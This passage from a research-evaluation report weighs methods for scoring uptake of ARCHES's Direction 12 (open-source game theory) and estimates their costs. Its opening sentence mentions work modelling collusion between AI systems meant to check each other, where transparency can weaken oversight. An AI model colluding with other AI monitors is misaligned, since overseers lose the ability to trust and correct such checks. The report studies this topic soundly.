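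Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that developers want to use as checks on each other, so in their setting more transparency can make oversight worse. This is very close to Critch and Krueger's interest in AI overseers and their warning about coordination that leaves people out. But neither Duclaux and colleagues nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite ARCHES. Both groups' results build on the 2022 paper, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also cites.

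Duclaux and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with the term "open-source game theory", even though they also cite the 2019 article with that term in its title. A scorer who relied on their account would date the term to two years after ARCHES and could easily give ARCHES some of the credit.

### The scores

| Method | Evidence found | Verdict it supports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | About 44 citations for the whole of ARCHES, none assigned to a direction | None for Direction 12 | High that the count can't settle the question |
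| Citation context | No coded passage cites ARCHES for Direction 12, and Critch and colleagues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and Duclaux and colleagues don't cite it at all | No visible uptake | Low to moderate, since most citing papers are still uncoded |
| Author tracing | Critch published the main theorem in 2019 and built on it in 2022 | Critch continued his own earlier work | High that the work began before ARCHES, low on whether ARCHES affected the 2022 paper |
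| Convergence | Tennenholtz in 2004 and Bárász and co-authors in 2014 had started the subject, and recent papers build on them | The subject would probably exist without ARCHES | High for the subject as a whole, moderate for its use in AI oversight |
| Interviews | None yet. Ask Critch, Dennis and Russell when they began the 2022 paper and why, and ask later authors whether they knew of Direction 12 | None yet | None yet |

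The verdicts differ most on the 2022 paper. Someone who followed the publications of Critch, an ARCHES co-author, forward from 2020 would find a whole paper on Direction 12 and would probably record a success. Following them backward as well turns up the 2019 article, which makes the 2022 paper look like the next step in a project already under way. Citation context misses the 2022 paper because the paper doesn't cite ARCHES.

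A scorer who used only citation context might also conclude that nobody was interested in Direction 12. The convergence evidence shows that the subject is active and that researchers reach it through the technical papers of Tennenholtz, Bárász and Critch. If ARCHES had never come out, those papers would still have provided the definitions, theorems and open problems that the recent work uses.

The 2022 paper's uptake of Direction 12 is therefore "possible" at most on the scale for grading interviews and documents. Critch knew about the direction, but no evidence yet connects it to the decision to write the paper. Writing ARCHES could have prompted him to apply the logic to institutions, but economists had already used similar models for commitments between institutions in 2010.

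Three emails might settle this. In a footnote, Critch and colleagues mention comments from several earlier reviewers, so a draft existed before the paper came out in August 2022. If Critch has a 2019 draft with the same theorems and the section on institutions, the scorer can rule out uptake. If the first draft dates from late 2020, it would be worth asking Dennis how he got involved. He also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with 43 others, and that paper cites ARCHES, so he may remember when he first read the agenda.

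### What it would cost to score all twenty-nine

Some of this work is needed only once. A coder who reads all 44 citing papers can record citations for every direction at once, and the same list of Critch's and Krueger's publications can be used for all twenty-nine directions. Each direction needs its own search for similar work and its own interviews. The figures in this table are invented, but the proportions seem realistic.

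| Method | Days for the whole report | Days for each direction | Total days for 29 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation context | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Author tracing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Convergence | 0 | 3 | 87 |
| Interviews, eight for each direction | 0 | 4 | 116 |
| All four | 9 | 7 | 212 |

That is about a year's work for one person, and finding enough people to interview could be harder than finding the time. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 completed at least one rating. They had to leave out areas with two or fewer ratings, and the top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Eight interviews on each of the twenty-nine directions would make 232, which would take about 2,250 invitations at the same response rate.

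Personal approaches should do better than that. But respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey averaged about ten ratings each, because an expert can have an opinion on many areas. An interview about how a project began covers only projects the interviewee helped to choose.

The quickest useful shortcut is to read the existing work that ARCHES lists under each direction. For Direction 12, this takes a few minutes and leads to Tennenholtz's paper and Critch's 2019 article. Because both predate ARCHES, later activity in this direction would be weak evidence of ARCHES's influence.

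The scorer can then find a few of the most relevant recent papers on each direction and search their reference lists. "Krueger" is a better search term than "Critch" here, because the papers by Duclaux et al. and by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Critch for other work. If these two checks took half a day per direction, they would add 14.5 days to the nine days needed for citation context and author tracing.

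The scorer could limit the full search and the interviews to perhaps six directions where the verdicts disagree or where little work existed before 2020. This would take another 42 days and bring the total to about 66, less than a third of the time needed to cover every direction this way. This approach would miss cases where ARCHES changed somebody's plans in an already busy field. The six directions also wouldn't be typical, so the scorer couldn't use them to estimate how often ARCHES had led to uptake.

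Scoring a random sample of directions would avoid that bias but could easily miss the successes. If ARCHES had led to strong uptake on three of the twenty-nine directions, a random sample of eight would miss all three about 36% of the time. A funder who wants to know which directions benefited should therefore look at all of them quickly rather than study a few thoroughly.

### The case for plain counts

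Someone who prefers plain counts could cite the table of scores in their favour, because almost every verdict in it required judgement. Two scorers could disagree about the 2022 paper, each sincerely believing they had followed the evidence. One who admired ARCHES could classify it as uptake, citing Critch's remark that writing ARCHES had shaped his views, while a sceptic could call it a continuation of the 2019 article.

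A citation count is crude, but it may be better than a subtler measure because it leaves its user much less room to drift towards the answer they wanted. Anyone who looks up the same record in the same index on the same day gets the same number, so a critic can check it in a minute. A funder can compare fifty agendas in an afternoon, which would be impossible with interviews. The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues also showed that counts have some connection to influence.

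This is a good argument for using citation counts to compare large groups of papers, but a much weaker one for comparing a few agendas. It fails for individual directions, because dividing the 44 citations equally would give Direction 12 the same score as a direction nobody has worked on.

A scorer's preferences can also affect a count, because the scorer chooses what to count. Someone who wanted Direction 12 to look successful could count citations of the 2022 paper and credit them to ARCHES, while someone who wanted it to look unsuccessful could count only papers that cite ARCHES by name for Direction 12, and so far would find none. Readers could easily check either number, but that wouldn't show whether the scorer had counted the right thing.

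Better ways to limit bias include using a second coder, deciding before looking at any papers how to classify later work by ARCHES's authors, and publishing the evidence behind each verdict. A critic who thinks the 2022 paper belongs under uptake could then change that verdict and see how much difference it makes.
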